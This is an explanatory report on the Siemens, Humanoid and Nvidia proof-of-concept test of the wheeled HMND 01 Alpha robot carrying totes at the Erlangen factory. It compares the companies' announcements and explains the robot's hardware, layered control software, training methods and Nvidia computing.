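# The Siemens, Nvidia and Humanoid test of the HMND 01 robot at the Erlangen factory

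## What was tested at Erlangen, and who took part?

HMND 01 Alpha is a two-armed, wheeled robot that the British company Humanoid makes for industrial work. For two weeks it worked in an electronics factory that Siemens, the German engineering group, runs in Erlangen, Bavaria. It took containers off a stack, carried them to a conveyor and set them down where human workers collected them. Humanoid (2026) announced the result on 15 January 2026. Siemens (2026) announced it again on 16 April in a joint release with Humanoid, this time with the American chipmaker Nvidia as a partner. The companies report 60 container moves an hour, more than eight hours of uptime (time running or ready to run) and success rates above 90 percent for picking up and placing containers.

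The containers are totes, which are reusable, usually plastic boxes for moving parts around a factory or warehouse. Shifting them is repetitive and tiring, and people still do much of it. Robot arms have welded cars for decades, but a conventional arm stands in one place and works best when every part arrives in the same position. Automation has had more trouble where objects lie a little differently each time or where the machine has to fit in with people. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (2026) connects this difficulty with the choice of task. Makers of humanoid robots propose to overcome it by copying the build and movement of the human body. Siemens' *Humanoids loading crates and robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* (2026) describes the hope that such a robot can use workstations and tools designed for people without any changes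 to them.

Whether HMND 01 Alpha counts as a humanoid is partly a matter of taste. It stands 2.2 metres tall and has a torso, two arms and a head with cameras, but no legs. Robotics engineers would call it a mobile manipulator, meaning one or more arms on a base that drives around, and that term is more exact. The January release quotes Humanoid's founder, Artem Sokolov, on the potential of "humanoid robots", but The Robot Report's *Humanoid and Siemens proof of concept shows the way to industrial deployments* (2026) has "mobile manipulator robots" in the same quotation. The German technology site heise online calls the robot "semi-humanoid" in *Siemens tests autonomous humanoid AI robot in Erlangen plant*. The robot drove on a flat factory floor at Erlangen, so the result doesn't show whether a machine with legs could do the same job.

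### The three companies

Humanoid supplied the robot and its control software for the Erlangen test and did the preparatory work. Sokolov founded the company in London in May 2024 after selling his family's jewellery business, according to The Next Web's *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*. It announced the Erlangen result about twenty months later. Its legal name is SKL Robotics Ltd, and Companies House, the British company register, lists a director who took office on 3 May 2024. In a release of 2 January 2026, Humanoid (2026) said that it had 200 staff, including former employees of Apple, Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Nvidia, and that it had built the HMND 01 Alpha prototype in seven months. It also makes a version that walks on two legs.

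Siemens, a much larger company with around 318,000 employees and revenue of €78.9 billion in its 2025 financial year, provided the site and the task. Stephan Schlauss, who heads manufacturing for the group's motion control business, described the Erlangen factory as Siemens' "customer zero", which The Next Web explains as meaning that Siemens tries a technology in its own plant before offering it to customers. Siemens hosted the trial and had a real stack of totes to clear, but it also sells the automation equipment and software that connect robots to the rest of a factory, and the April release promotes those products at length. Its verdict on the trial is useful because it knows its own factory, but it is not a disinterested buyer.

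The factory is still a showcase. Siemens' Chinese-language release from October 2026, *西门子携手NVIDIA，共建AI驱动的自主工厂*, presents further AI systems at Erlangen and describes the plant as a worldwide blueprint for autonomous manufacturing. This description doesn't mean that AI already runs the whole plant. In its report on the robot trial, heise online wrote of a "completely AI-controlled plant", but the April release describes fully AI-driven factories as something Siemens and Nvidia intend to build.

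Nvidia's role is the least clear, because the January announcement does not mention the company. In April Siemens described the robot as built with Nvidia's "physical AI stack". Physical AI is the industry's name for AI that controls machines in the physical world, and the stack consists of a computer on the robot and software for simulating and training it. If the April account is right, some of this technology must have been used before the trial, because Siemens credits design work in simulation with cutting the prototype's development to seven months, and Humanoid was already citing that figure at the start of January. The difference between the two announcements therefore probably reflects a change in publicity more than a change in the robot.

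Neither announcement says that Nvidia staff were in the factory or that Nvidia helped measure the results. Min's Euronews article, *Can AI robots work alongside humans?*, nonetheless named Siemens and Nvidia as the companies that had tested the robot, with Humanoid as their partner. Based on the published record, Nvidia is more accurately described as a supplier. Humanoid built and prepared the robot, and Siemens and Humanoid assessed it together.

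### From a replica to the factory floor

Humanoid and Siemens call the project a proof of concept. In industry, this is a short, limited trial that checks whether a system can do a task before anyone decides whether to buy it. Success is a reason to go on to a longer trial, but it does not commit the customer to anything. In January, the two companies said only that they were "open to" adding further tasks and "may" progress to using more robots across Siemens' factories.

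The work had two phases. In the first, on Humanoid's own premises, the team built what the company calls a "physical twin" and used it for testing and making quick changes. Humanoid does not describe the twin in detail. The term plays on "digital twin", a computer model of a machine or factory, and probably means a full-size copy of the work area, with a stack of totes and a place to put them down. Engineers can repeat the task in such a copy as often as they like, without delaying anyone's work if a tote is dropped.

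Much of the preparation for such a job is training the model that controls the robot's movements. In imitation learning, a common method, a person steers the robot through the task by remote control (teleoperation) while engineers record the camera images and arm movements. They then train the model to reproduce those movements in similar scenes. Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations. The model attempts the task repeatedly, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Training then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The April release mentions reinforcement learning among the uses of Nvidia's software but does not specify which parts of the Erlangen task Humanoid trained this way.

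Operators can also use teleoperation to free a robot that gets stuck, for example with a tote half off the stack. Roboticists count this as an intervention, along with any time somebody walks over to correct, restart or reset the machine. For the Erlangen test, Humanoid gave one success rate for picking and placing overall and another for picking and placing autonomously. That distinction makes sense only if people sometimes helped, or at least might have. Neither announcement includes a count of interventions.

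In the second phase, the two weeks at Erlangen, the robot picked totes from a storage stack, drove them to the conveyor and placed them at the pickup point, repeating this until the stack was empty. The companies report that the robot met all the targets they had set beforehand. Besides the hourly rate and uptime, the January list includes work with two sizes of tote and more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomous operation.

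It is unclear how much the factory depended on the robot during the test. Humanoid wrote of "real operations" and a "real-world production environment", and The Next Web reported that a failure would have had real consequences for production. But the companies have not published what share of the factory's totes the robot handled, or whether a worker stood by to take over. The number of robots is also slightly uncertain, because the January release mentions one HMND 01 Alpha at the site and, a few paragraphs later, "the robots" that the partners assessed there.

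### Two announcements, one test

Most readers will have heard of the Erlangen trial through the release that Siemens and Humanoid issued on 16 April, which the general press picked up. It came out a few days before Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair where Siemens was about to exhibit. It is the longer of the two announcements but contains less about the trial.

| | 15 January 2026 | 16 April 2026 |
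|---|---|---|
| Published by | Humanoid | Siemens and Humanoid |
| Time on site | two weeks | not stated |
| Throughput | 60 tote moves an hour | 60 tote moves an hour |
| Tote sizes | two | not stated |
| Continuous autonomous work | more than 30 minutes | not stated |
| Uptime | more than 8 hours | more than 8 hours |
| Overall pick-and-place success | above 90% | not stated |
| Autonomous pick-and-place success | above 90% | above 90% |
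| Nvidia | not mentioned | supplier of computing hardware and software |

Omitting the 30-minute figure made it easy to read "uptime exceeding 8 hours" as meaning that the robot worked alone through a whole shift. The story spread in that form, though neither announcement makes that claim. Min reported that the robot had "operated autonomously for more than eight hours", and The Next Web reported in its headline that it had passed an eight-hour shift.

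There is no good evidence that the robot returned to Erlangen in the spring for a second test with Nvidia's technology on board, although the April release could suggest this, since it also gives no date for the test and opens with "today announced". The figures common to both releases are identical, which would be odd for two separate trials, though less so if they are targets the robot only had to reach. The day after the April release, The Robot Report's *Siemens and Humanoid test HMND 01 Alpha for logistics tasks* (2026) noted that the companies had first announced the proof of concept in January. The picture in Humanoid's own copy of the April release also has almost the same file name as the one in the January announcement.

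Siemens's Hungarian branch published a release on 24 June that describes a single two-week trial at Erlangen, combining the two tote sizes from January with the Nvidia technology from April. If there had been a second, more advanced run, Siemens would probably have mentioned it there.

The Erlangen test could also be confused with a demonstration planned for the Hannover Messe trade fair. In a preview of 25 February, Siemens (2026) said its stand would feature an AI-enabled humanoid robot packing newly made shoes into bags as part of a small production line. That was a different task, shown at a fair, and adds nothing to the Erlangen results. The companies also announced the Erlangen test before the fair, not at it as The Next Web reported, since The Robot Report was still describing Hannover Messe as "next week" on 17 April. So 16 April 2026 is best understood only as the date of the announcement.

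The dates of the factory trial are less certain. The Next Web dates it to "two weeks in January 2026", but this fits poorly with the first announcement, in which Humanoid described the project as complete on Thursday 15 January. Fourteen days on site before that date would have had to begin on New Year's Day. Two working weeks from the first Monday of the month would have ended on Friday 16 January, a day after the companies published the results, and they would have needed time before publication to calculate the figures and agree on a text.

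Humanoid's release of 2 January suggests an earlier date. It said the company had "already completed its first commercial proofs of concept" with industrial and automotive technology companies, which it did not name. Siemens fits that description, and if it was one of them, the two weeks at Erlangen fell in 2025, probably towards the end of the year because the robot was so new. The company's calendar is weaker evidence for this date. On 6 January, Sokolov was due to show an HMND 01 Alpha in Las Vegas, picking metal bearing rings out of a bin at the stand of the German parts maker Schaeffler, but Humanoid may have had a second robot available for Erlangen. Late 2025 is an inference, but it fits the company's statements better than a trial that began on a public holiday.

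## How does the robot carry a container from stack to conveyor?

At 60 moves an hour, HMND 01 Alpha has an average of one minute to find the stack, grip a tote, lift it clear, drive it to the conveyor, put it down at the pickup point and go back for the next one. Humanoid (2026) calls the job "tote-to-conveyor destacking".

The robot's movements differ slightly from one tote to the next. Each tote it removes lowers the top of the stack by the height of that tote. A conventional arm could subtract a fixed distance each time only if the totes were all the same size and stacked squarely, and the Erlangen test used two sizes. The robot also drives away between lifts, and if it stops three centimetres further left when it returns, its arms have to reach three centimetres further right. A movement that worked for one tote may therefore miss the next, so the robot needs to look at the stack again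 before each lift.

Accounts differ slightly on where the tote ends up. Humanoid's wording doesn't make clear whether the pickup point was on the belt or beside it. Siemens said in June that the robot placed the crates on the conveyor and then set them down at a handoff point. The Robot Report captioned Siemens' photograph as showing the robot picking up a tote from a conveyor, the reverse of the announced task. The caption is weak evidence of a different task, because a still picture can't show which way a tote is moving.

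The companies have not published the height of the stack, the weight of the totes, the distance to the conveyor or the time each step took. In a later experiment, described in Humanoid's June 2026 technical post *KinetIQ Ascend*, a robot took 22.9 seconds on average to lift a tote from a table to chest height with both arms, using a control model trained only on human demonstrations. If the Erlangen lift took about as long, some 37 seconds of the minute remained for driving to the conveyor, placing the tote and driving back. But the totes in the later experiment lay at arbitrary angles, so lifting one from a tidy stack may have been quicker.

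### The robot's body

The robot is 2.2 metres tall and weighs 300 kilograms. Humanoid's product page, *Alpha Wheeled*, also lists a top speed of 2 metres a second, about jogging pace, and 29 degrees of freedom, not counting the hands. A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving, and in a robot like this it is usually one motorised joint.

The robot can carry up to 15 kilograms with both arms, including the weight of the tote. According to Wessling's (2025) trade press report on the launch, it can lift more when the load is close to its body. This is because a closer load exerts less torque on the shoulders. A 15-kilogram load held 60 centimetres in front of them exerts about 88 newton metres, and at 30 centimetres the torque is half that.

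Vertical reach matters as much as strength when handling a stack, because the top tote may be at head height and the bottom one close to the ground. According to Wessling, the robot can reach from the floor to 2 metres and up to 60 centimetres into a shelf. Sotirios Stasinopoulos, Humanoid's chief product officer, later put the upper limit at 1.5 metres with the arms fully extended, in an interview summarised in humanoid.guide's *Humanoid AI puts HMND 01 humanoid on wheels for industry*. The two figures may refer to different arm positions, since an arm stretched forward can't also stretch upward.

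The robot is available with either five-fingered hands, which have 12 degrees of freedom each, or parallel grippers, which have one because their two jaws only move together or apart. Neither announcement specifies which it used at Erlangen. Grippers seem more likely, because a tote has a rim or handles to hold and Wessling describes the gripper as the option for simple or heavy handling. Grippers also reduce the number of movements the software has to control, which leaves less room for error.

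The robot's head has colour cameras covering all directions and two depth sensors, which measure the distance to each visible surface. The colour images help the software recognise a tote, and the depth images help it work out how far the hands must move to reach the rim. Other sensors measure forces along three axes and torques around them. In principle, these can detect that a hand has hit the tote below, or that the load has slipped, before the cameras show a problem.

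The product page gives an average run time of four hours. *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha* (Oitzman, 2026) lists eight hours with automatic charging in a comparison of Humanoid's two robots, so a full shift apparently includes time at a charger.

### Why wheels?

Oitzman reports that the robot's base has four wheels, and Siemens describes it as omnidirectional, meaning it can move sideways as well as forwards. If the robot stops slightly to one side of the stack, it can move straight across, whereas a car would have to reverse and try again.

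In *Humanoid says its first bipedal robot can start walking* (Wessling, 2025), Humanoid's founder, Artem Sokolov, said the company chose wheels because a wheeled robot was simpler and safer and could reach the market sooner. It also let the company work on handling objects without solving balance at the same time. A walking robot that lifts a tote has to shift its weight as it takes the load, or it will topple forwards. HMND 01 Alpha stands on four wheels, and a 15-kilogram tote adds only a twentieth to its weight.

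Sokolov also argued that most tasks don't need legs, because most factories and warehouses have flat floors, wide aisles and goods lifts, and most items there weigh less than 15 kilograms. The point about floors is good, but the weight of the items has little bearing on whether a robot needs legs, because it determines how strong the arms must be, whatever the robot stands on. Humanoid's two-legged model has the same 15-kilogram limit.

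The share of work that wheeled robots can do is less certain. Humanoid claims around 80 percent of use cases in logistics on its *Wheeled* page, and Stasinopoulos put the share at "more than 85 or 90%" of use cases. Both are estimates from a company that sells a wheeled robot. However, the company spends about 90 percent of its engineering effort on that robot, according to humanoid.guide, which suggests it believes its own estimates.

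Other robot makers disagree about whether humanoids need legs, and Kelly (2026) collected their arguments in *Do Humanoid Robots Really Need Legs?* for Bloomberg Businessweek. Andrea Thomaz, who runs the hospital robot company Diligent Robotics, points out that a wheeled robot can stop without having to balance and won't fall on anybody if the power fails. Legs also need more motors and more energy. But Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics argues that legs make a robot more reliable in spaces built for people, and asks whether people would rather stand on two feet or on a Segway. At Agility's own facility, its Digit robot lifts 50-pound (about 23 kg) containers onto a conveyor, bending its knees and hips to reach low shelves.

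Digit shows that a legged robot can do this kind of job, but nothing in the published description of the Erlangen task required legs. There were no stairs, and a moving torso can do some of what Digit does with its knees. The case for wheels is strong when the stack and conveyor are on one level. Hurst's argument is stronger for a robot that must go anywhere a worker can.

Some trade journalists also avoid the word "humanoid" for this machine because of the disagreement about legs. At the launch in September 2025, Wessling called it a "dual-armed mobile manipulator" and compared it with other wheeled robots, including an industrial model that mounts robot arms on a self-driving base. In December she described the two-legged version as Humanoid's "first humanoid robot", which excludes the earlier wheeled one. Kelly uses the term more loosely and applies it to Moxi, a wheeled hospital robot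 that carries packages in drawers.

The term "mobile manipulator" helps a factory manager compare the robot with the right alternatives, which are other arms on wheels and perhaps a fixed arm beside the conveyor. "Humanoid" can suggest abilities the robot doesn't have. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Kelly that people who see a robot walk assume it can also climb, jump and run.

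### Four layers of software

Humanoid uses software called KinetIQ to turn a request for work into movement. The company has not said which version ran at Erlangen. Its January announcement does not mention KinetIQ, and in April Siemens called the robot "powered by KinetIQ" without giving a version. The fullest description, Humanoid's *KinetIQ* overview, appeared after the trial, on 5 February 2026 according to Humanoid's *Technology* page.

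An earlier version of the same design probably controlled the robot in the factory. Humanoid writes that it had no older software for moving and handling objects to carry over and used vision-language-action models (VLAs) from the start. A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. The company is unlikely to have built a very different system for Siemens a few weeks or months earlier, though it may have added some features later.

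The overview numbers the layers from System 3 at the top to System 0 at the bottom. Each one gives goals to the layer below. Applied to a single tote, the work divides like this:

| Layer | Its part in moving a tote | Rate | Updates in a 60-second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 3 | assigns the job to a robot | seconds to minutes | no fixed number |
| System 2 | chooses the next step and monitors it | seconds to minutes | no fixed number |
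| System 1 | sets target poses from camera images | 10 a second | 600 |
| System 0 | turns target poses into joint commands | 50 a second | 3,000 |
| Low-level control | drives the joints and yields on contact | 1,000 a second | 60,000 |

A pose specifies where a hand should be and which way it should face. The last column is the rate multiplied by 60 seconds. For every new set of target poses, System 0 issues five sets of joint commands, and the low-level controller makes a hundred adjustments. The figure of 600 assumes that System 1 runs for the whole minute. It may run for less, because Humanoid treats navigation as a separate tool that System 2 can call, and the arms do little more than hold the container while the robot drives.

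The layers work at different speeds because they solve different problems. A large neural network is too slow to react to a collision that lasts a few thousandths of a second, and a motor controller has no information about which tote to take next. Humanoid also says that separating the layers makes them easier to test and replace. It expects the layers to become less distinct as the technology improves.

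### From a work order to "lift the tote"

System 3 coordinates a fleet. It takes tasks from a customer's warehouse or business software and, according to humanoid.guide, assigns them to robots based on location, battery level and the type of hand fitted. According to The Robot Report's *KinetIQ framework from Humanoid orchestrates robot fleets* (2026), it receives new and changed tasks from the site's systems and reports progress, completed work and problems back to them.

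Humanoid compares the workflows in this layer to Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places when certain conditions hold. For the Erlangen job, one could draw three places, "in the stack", "on the robot" and "at the pickup point", with each tote as a token. A token can move from the first place to the second only if there is a tote in the stack and a robot with empty hands. The job is over when the first place contains no tokens.

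With one robot and one stack, System 3 has very little to coordinate, and a worker pressing a start button could do its job. It becomes useful when several robots share several tasks, or when one robot has to leave its station to charge and another takes over. The announcements don't mention any such coordination at Erlangen.

System 2 plans for the individual robot. It uses a language model that can also process images, and humanoid.guide gives Google's Gemini as an example. The model chooses from tools such as driving to a location, looking for an object or running a handling skill. Each tool has conditions that must hold before it starts and a result that System 2 can check afterwards. For a tote, a plausible plan is to drive to the stack, check that a tote is there, lift it, check that the robot is holding it, drive to the conveyor, place it and check the pickup point.

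Humanoid has described this planning in two ways. According to humanoid.guide, the model breaks a job down into a deterministic workflow that people can check before the robot starts. Humanoid wrote in *Introducing KinetIQ*, its launch note from early February, that plans change with what the robot sees and do not rely on fixed sequences. It also wrote that users can save a plan and run it again, so both descriptions may be true. For a task as repetitive as emptying a stack, a factory would probably prefer a saved plan, with new decisions only when something goes wrong.

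System 2 works with statements such as "tote held" or "placing failed", and never deals with joint angles or the exact path of a hand. It passes System 1 instructions in ordinary language, such as Humanoid's example "Lift the tote". The instructions change only every few seconds or minutes, so a half-second delay in the planning model does little harm.

### From camera images to hand movements

System 1 determines how to lift this particular tote. Its VLA receives the instruction, images from several cameras and the current state of the robot's body, and returns target poses for parts such as the hands and torso.

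Most VLAs have two main parts, according to *ActionCache* (2026): a vision-language model and an action head. The vision-language model is a network trained on large numbers of images and texts, and the action head converts that network's internal representation of the scene into movements. The training images include many kinds of containers, so engineers don't have to teach the model from scratch what a box looks like. Humanoid acknowledges that these models handle physics poorly because their training material is mostly static. A model may recognise a full tote but be unable to predict how its contents will slide.

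There are two common types of action head. An autoregressive head produces movements piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. A flow-matching head starts with random numbers and turns them into a usable sequence of movements in several steps. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these steps add to the delay before the robot acts. Humanoid supports both types. Its flow-matching model has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and takes about 34 milliseconds to produce an output on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

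That delay is one reason the model predicts more than one movement at a time. The robot carries out 30 to 50 actions a second, so at the upper rate it needs a new one every 20 milliseconds. If the model took 34 milliseconds to return each action, it would always be late. System 1 instead predicts a chunk, a sequence of actions covering the next one or two seconds, and the robot starts on it while the model prepares another.

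The robot normally uses only the beginning of each chunk of predicted actions. In its June post, Humanoid describes two-second chunks of 60 actions, or 30 actions a second. The robot carries out the first six actions, which take 200 milliseconds, and then switches to a newer chunk. The other 54 are a reserve in case the next chunk arrives late. This gives five updates a second, fewer than the 10 in the February overview but within the launch note's range of 5 to 10. At that rate, System 1 would produce 300 chunks in a one-minute move, compared with 600 at 10 updates a second.

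Because the model prepares the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, the hand moves before the new chunk is ready. If a prediction takes 100 milliseconds and the hand is moving towards the tote at half a metre a second, the hand travels five centimetres in that time. If the new chunk starts from the old position, the arm will jerk. Waiting for each prediction before moving again would avoid the mismatch but would make the robot stop and start.

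Humanoid's solution is called prefix conditioning. While the model calculates a new chunk, the robot carries out a few more actions from the old one. These actions are already set, so the software gives them to the model as an extra input, the prefix. With a delay of 100 milliseconds and 30 actions a second, the prefix is three actions long, and the model has to plan a smooth continuation from the fourth. To train the model to do this, engineers take chunks from recorded demonstrations and reveal the first few actions, which the model must reproduce before continuing. They vary the number of revealed actions to prepare the model for shorter and longer delays.

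Humanoid names a similar method as the closest published one. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, describe it precisely. If a chunk contains *H* actions, the robot carries out *s* of them before switching and the calculation takes as long as *d* actions, then the old chunk can cover the gap only if

*d* ≤ *H* − *s*.

In Humanoid's June figures, *H* is 60 and *s* is 6, so the delay could reach 54 actions, or 1.8 seconds, before the robot ran out of planned movements. The robot would stop performing well at much shorter delays, because near that limit it would be acting on a view of the stack almost two seconds old.

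Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, compared their method with an earlier technique that uses extra calculation during each prediction to make chunks fit together. In simulation, the new method did better when the delay was two actions or longer. When a real robot built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two methods performed about equally well, but the new one cut the delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. Both were faster than a robot that waited for each chunk and paused visibly between them. These results are good evidence that the general idea works. Humanoid's version differs mainly in that it also works with autoregressive heads, and the company has not published a comparable test of it on totes.

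System 1 also estimates how many steps remain in the current task. During a normal lift, this estimate falls towards zero. If a hand misses the rim, the tote stays where it is and the estimate stops falling. System 2 receives the estimate and can retry the lift, change the instruction or ask for help.

A request for help goes to a person through System 3. According to the launch note, the person can give the robot a new instruction in words, steer it by remote control or move its joints directly, from a distance or on site. The robot's estimate of its progress can be wrong, because it comes from a neural network that has learned what progress usually looks like. If a tote is badly seated but appears to be in the hands, the robot could count the grip as a success until the tote slips.

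Humanoid suggests that the estimate could also be used to choose between chunks. The software can generate several, predict how far each would advance the task and carry out the best one. This takes more computation for each movement but should give better results, at least when the estimates are accurate.

### Holding one tote with two arms

System 0 receives the target poses and works out what each joint has to do. For the upper body, the February overview describes inverse kinematics, a standard calculation that finds joint angles that put a hand in the desired position. A pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so two hands have twelve. With 29 joints available, there is usually more than one solution. The robot might reach a low tote by stretching its arms or by using its torso. Engineers can set a preference, such as moving only the arms for precise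 work and using the torso as well for a long reach.

Two arms holding the same rigid box are harder to control than two arms working separately. If the hands move even slightly towards each other, they squeeze the tote, and if they move apart they pull at it or lose their grip. Small errors of this kind are likely if each hand follows its own path. System 0 can therefore lock the hands into a fixed relation. If the matrices *T*<sub>L</sub> and *T*<sub>R</sub> describe the poses of the left and right hands, the rule is

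*T*<sub>L</sub><sup>−1</sup> *T*<sub>R</sub> = constant.

The right hand keeps the same position and angle relative to the left hand as both move. Only six of the twelve numbers are then free to vary, and they describe the position and tilt of the tote. System 1 can switch the constraint on after the grip and off after the tote is down. Humanoid puts the constraint in System 0 because a neural network trained on examples can keep the hands roughly the right distance apart, but can't guarantee it.

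Below System 0, another control loop runs 1,000 times a second. It is compliant, so the arm gives way a little when it meets an unexpected force. If the tote touches the conveyor a few millimetres early, the arm can absorb the contact instead of pressing down until the next command arrives 20 milliseconds later.

Humanoid's two accounts of System 0 differ on how the wheeled robot carries a container. In the overview, inverse kinematics controls the arms and torso of both models, and only the legged model's balance and gait use reinforcement learning. In the launch note, published the same week, Humanoid wrote that both models use whole-body control trained by reinforcement learning, with about 15,000 hours of simulated experience. The overview is more detailed and fits the task of carrying a tote better, because inverse kinematics can easily include a hard constraint between the two hands.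 It is still unclear which account describes the robot used at Erlangen.

### Teaching the lift from demonstrations

Training for a new skill starts with imitation learning, which uses recordings of an operator steering the robot by remote control. To teach the robot to lift a tote, the operator would repeat the lift many times, with the stack at different heights and the robot standing in slightly different places.

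Humanoid does not expect its VLA to perform arbitrary new tasks on request without such examples, because it says the technology cannot yet do this. It is building a "capability factory", a set of tools for teaching and refining one skill after another. The company aims to let trainers without an engineering degree produce a reliable skill in hours from a small number of demonstrations, but it has not published how many demonstrations or hours the Erlangen task needed.

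Operators can spend most of their time demonstrating the difficult part of the cycle, because a technique that Humanoid calls behaviour gluing combines separately recorded segments into one skill. Gripping a tote whose position varies is much harder than moving one that is already in the robot's hands. Humanoid's example is picking parts out of a bin to feed a machine, but dividing the work this way also makes sense for totes.

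The company also records the trained model as it runs, and successful attempts can become further training examples. In another method, called DAgger, the model controls the robot while a person supplies corrections, which engineers add to the training data. These corrections are valuable because an expert's demonstrations rarely include the situations that follow a mistake, such as a tote hanging from one of the robot's hands.

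In the June post, Humanoid describes another weakness of copying people. The operator remembers what happened earlier and may see the scene from a different angle, so the model has less information than the operator did. It can therefore learn to rely on something that merely accompanied success in the demonstrations. If every recorded lift showed the conveyor on the left, for example, the model might come to depend on that view and do worse when somebody moved a trolley in front of the conveyor.

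### Why faster playback makes grasps fail

A model trained on demonstrations also copies their pace, and people are slow when they control a robot remotely. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* that inexperienced operators often hesitate or pause, and that moving a robot by remote control takes longer than moving a gripper by hand. One remedy is to play the model's movements back faster, which Humanoid calls sport mode.

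Faster playback works only while every part of the robot can keep up. The grippers on HMND 01 Alpha normally close at their maximum speed even when the rest of the robot moves at the pace of the demonstrations. Suppose a gripper takes half a second to close and the operator waited 0.7 seconds before lifting. If playback is 2.6 times faster, the arm starts to lift after 0.27 seconds, when the jaws are just over halfway closed, and leaves the object behind.

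Forces also increase with speed. If a robot follows the same path *k* times faster, its speed rises by a factor of *k*, its acceleration by *k*² and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by *k*³. At 2.6 times the original speed, accelerations are 6.8 times as large and jerk is almost 18 times as large. A motor may not be able to supply the extra force, and the arm then lags behind its targets. Even with strong enough motors, a tote with loose parts inside will behave differently. *SAIL* (2025), a system for running robots faster than their demonstrations, corrects for changes in how the robot's controller behaves at higher speeds, but does not explicitly account for changes in how the robot and the object act on each other.

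Early on, Humanoid tried to make the robot faster by changing its training data. Its software speeds up the easy sections of each recording and leaves delicate ones, such as the grasp, at their original pace. The company compared three models on machine feeding: one at normal speed, one with playback 2.6 times faster and one trained on the selectively sped-up data. Faster playback lowered the success rate, which offset some of the benefit of the extra speed. The model trained on the altered data moved just as quickly, but its success rate fell much less and it handled more parts overall.

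Moon and colleagues found something similar using a different robot and a more elaborate method. They trained a model to predict how quickly people move along each part of a path, then used it to change the timing of remote-control recordings. On 120 simulated tasks, robots trained this way succeeded more often than robots whose playback was uniformly sped up to the same overall speed. In a real test, their robot stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, as often as before. When trained only on the fastest quarter of the demonstrations, it succeeded in 9 of 30. These tests didn't involve totes, but they support Humanoid's explanation that the timing of each part of the movement matters more than its overall speed.

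To speed up a recording selectively, someone has to decide which parts are delicate. In its June post, Humanoid called the technique a heuristic that fails if pushed too far. By then the company was using trial-and-error training to make the robot work faster than the operators.

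## What did Nvidia and Siemens supply?

Nvidia contributed a computer and two simulation programs to the Erlangen trial. Humanoid installed the computer, Jetson Thor, in HMND 01 Alpha to run its control models. Humanoid used the programs, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, to design its robots and train some of their software. Siemens hosted the trial, but neither Siemens nor Humanoid has documented the robot using any of the automation products that Siemens promoted alongside it in April.

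### The computer on the robot

Jetson Thor was the Nvidia product most directly involved in moving a tote. The VLA that plans the hand movements needs far more computing power than an ordinary industrial controller has, and Thor provides it in a module that can run on a robot's battery. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists two versions, with provisional figures for the smaller one.

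| | T5000 | T4000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 4-bit numbers, half the weights zero | 2,070 trillion operations a second | 1,200 trillion |
| Peak speed, 8-bit numbers, no zeros skipped | 517 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Memory | 128 GB | 64 GB |
| Memory speed | 273 GB a second | 273 GB a second |
| Power | 40–130 W | 40–70 W |

Nvidia advertises the figure in the first row, which the chip reaches only by using very low-precision numbers and skipping weights that are zero. Without those two techniques, the peak is a quarter as high. Nvidia also advertises 7.5 times the computing power of the previous model, Jetson AGX Orin, but in Maheshwari's own benchmarks two VLAs ran only 2.5 and 2.7 times as fast on Thor as on Orin.

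Memory speed probably explains part of the gap. To produce a new chunk of movements, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory at least once. Humanoid's VLA has 3 billion weights, which take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second, so it needs about 22 milliseconds to read them, however fast it calculates. With 10 updates a second, the robot has 100 milliseconds for each, so Thor is probably fast enough.

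Humanoid has published a timing for this model only on an H100, the much larger data-centre chip. Nvidia reports 120 action tokens a second on Thor for a different VLA, Physical Intelligence's PI 0.5. An action token is a small piece of a movement. Models differ in how many they use for each movement, so this figure can't be converted into an update rate for Humanoid's robot.

It is not quite certain which computer the robot carried at Erlangen. In an undated text from soon after Thor's release, Humanoid wrote that Thor powered both its wheeled and its two-legged prototypes. In December 2025, however, Humanoid listed the older Orin and an Intel i9 processor for the two-legged one. Humanoid (2025) again named Thor for both in a release dated 6 January 2025. The year should evidently be 2026, since Thor went on general sale only in August 2025. Oitzman's comparison from the same week as that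 release lists Thor for the wheeled robot and "Thor / Orin AGX" for the two-legged one.

The best evidence is Nvidia's statement in April that the robot at Erlangen ran on Thor. The reports of an Orin all concern the two-legged model, so Thor is very likely correct. It was probably the larger version, because Nvidia (2026) did not announce that the smaller T4000 was available until 5 January, ten days before Humanoid published the Erlangen results.

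A robot with Thor on board may still do some of its computing elsewhere. Humanoid runs its VLAs both on the robot and in the cloud, where engineers can try larger models without first adapting them to a small computer. Running them in the cloud adds an irregular network delay, which can leave visible pauses between movements. Humanoid hasn't published which arrangement it used at Erlangen. The choice would matter to a factory because a robot that gets its movement commands from a data centre soon stops if the connection fails.

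Humanoid and Nvidia are also working on a faster network inside the robot. It uses an Nvidia product that connects sensors to Thor over Ethernet and, according to Maheshwari, can send camera data straight into the graphics processor's memory. In January, Humanoid's chief technology officer, Jarad Cannon, described this as current development work, so it probably wasn't used in the trial.

### Designing a robot before building it

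Isaac Sim calculates how a robot would move before anyone has built it. Engineers enter the shape and mass of each part, the range of each joint, the torque of each motor, and properties of the surroundings such as friction. The program then advances time in small steps. At each step, it adds up the forces from motors, gravity and contact, works out the accelerations and moves every part slightly. It can also generate the images that the robot's cameras would record.

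Motors, joint strength and mass distribution affect one another, so engineers have to choose them together. For example, replacing an elbow motor that is too weak to lift a full tote might add a kilogram to the arm. If the elbow is 35 centimetres from the shoulder and the arm is stretched out horizontally, that kilogram adds about 3.4 newton metres to the load on the shoulder. The shoulder may then need a stronger motor too, which would raise the robot's centre of gravity.

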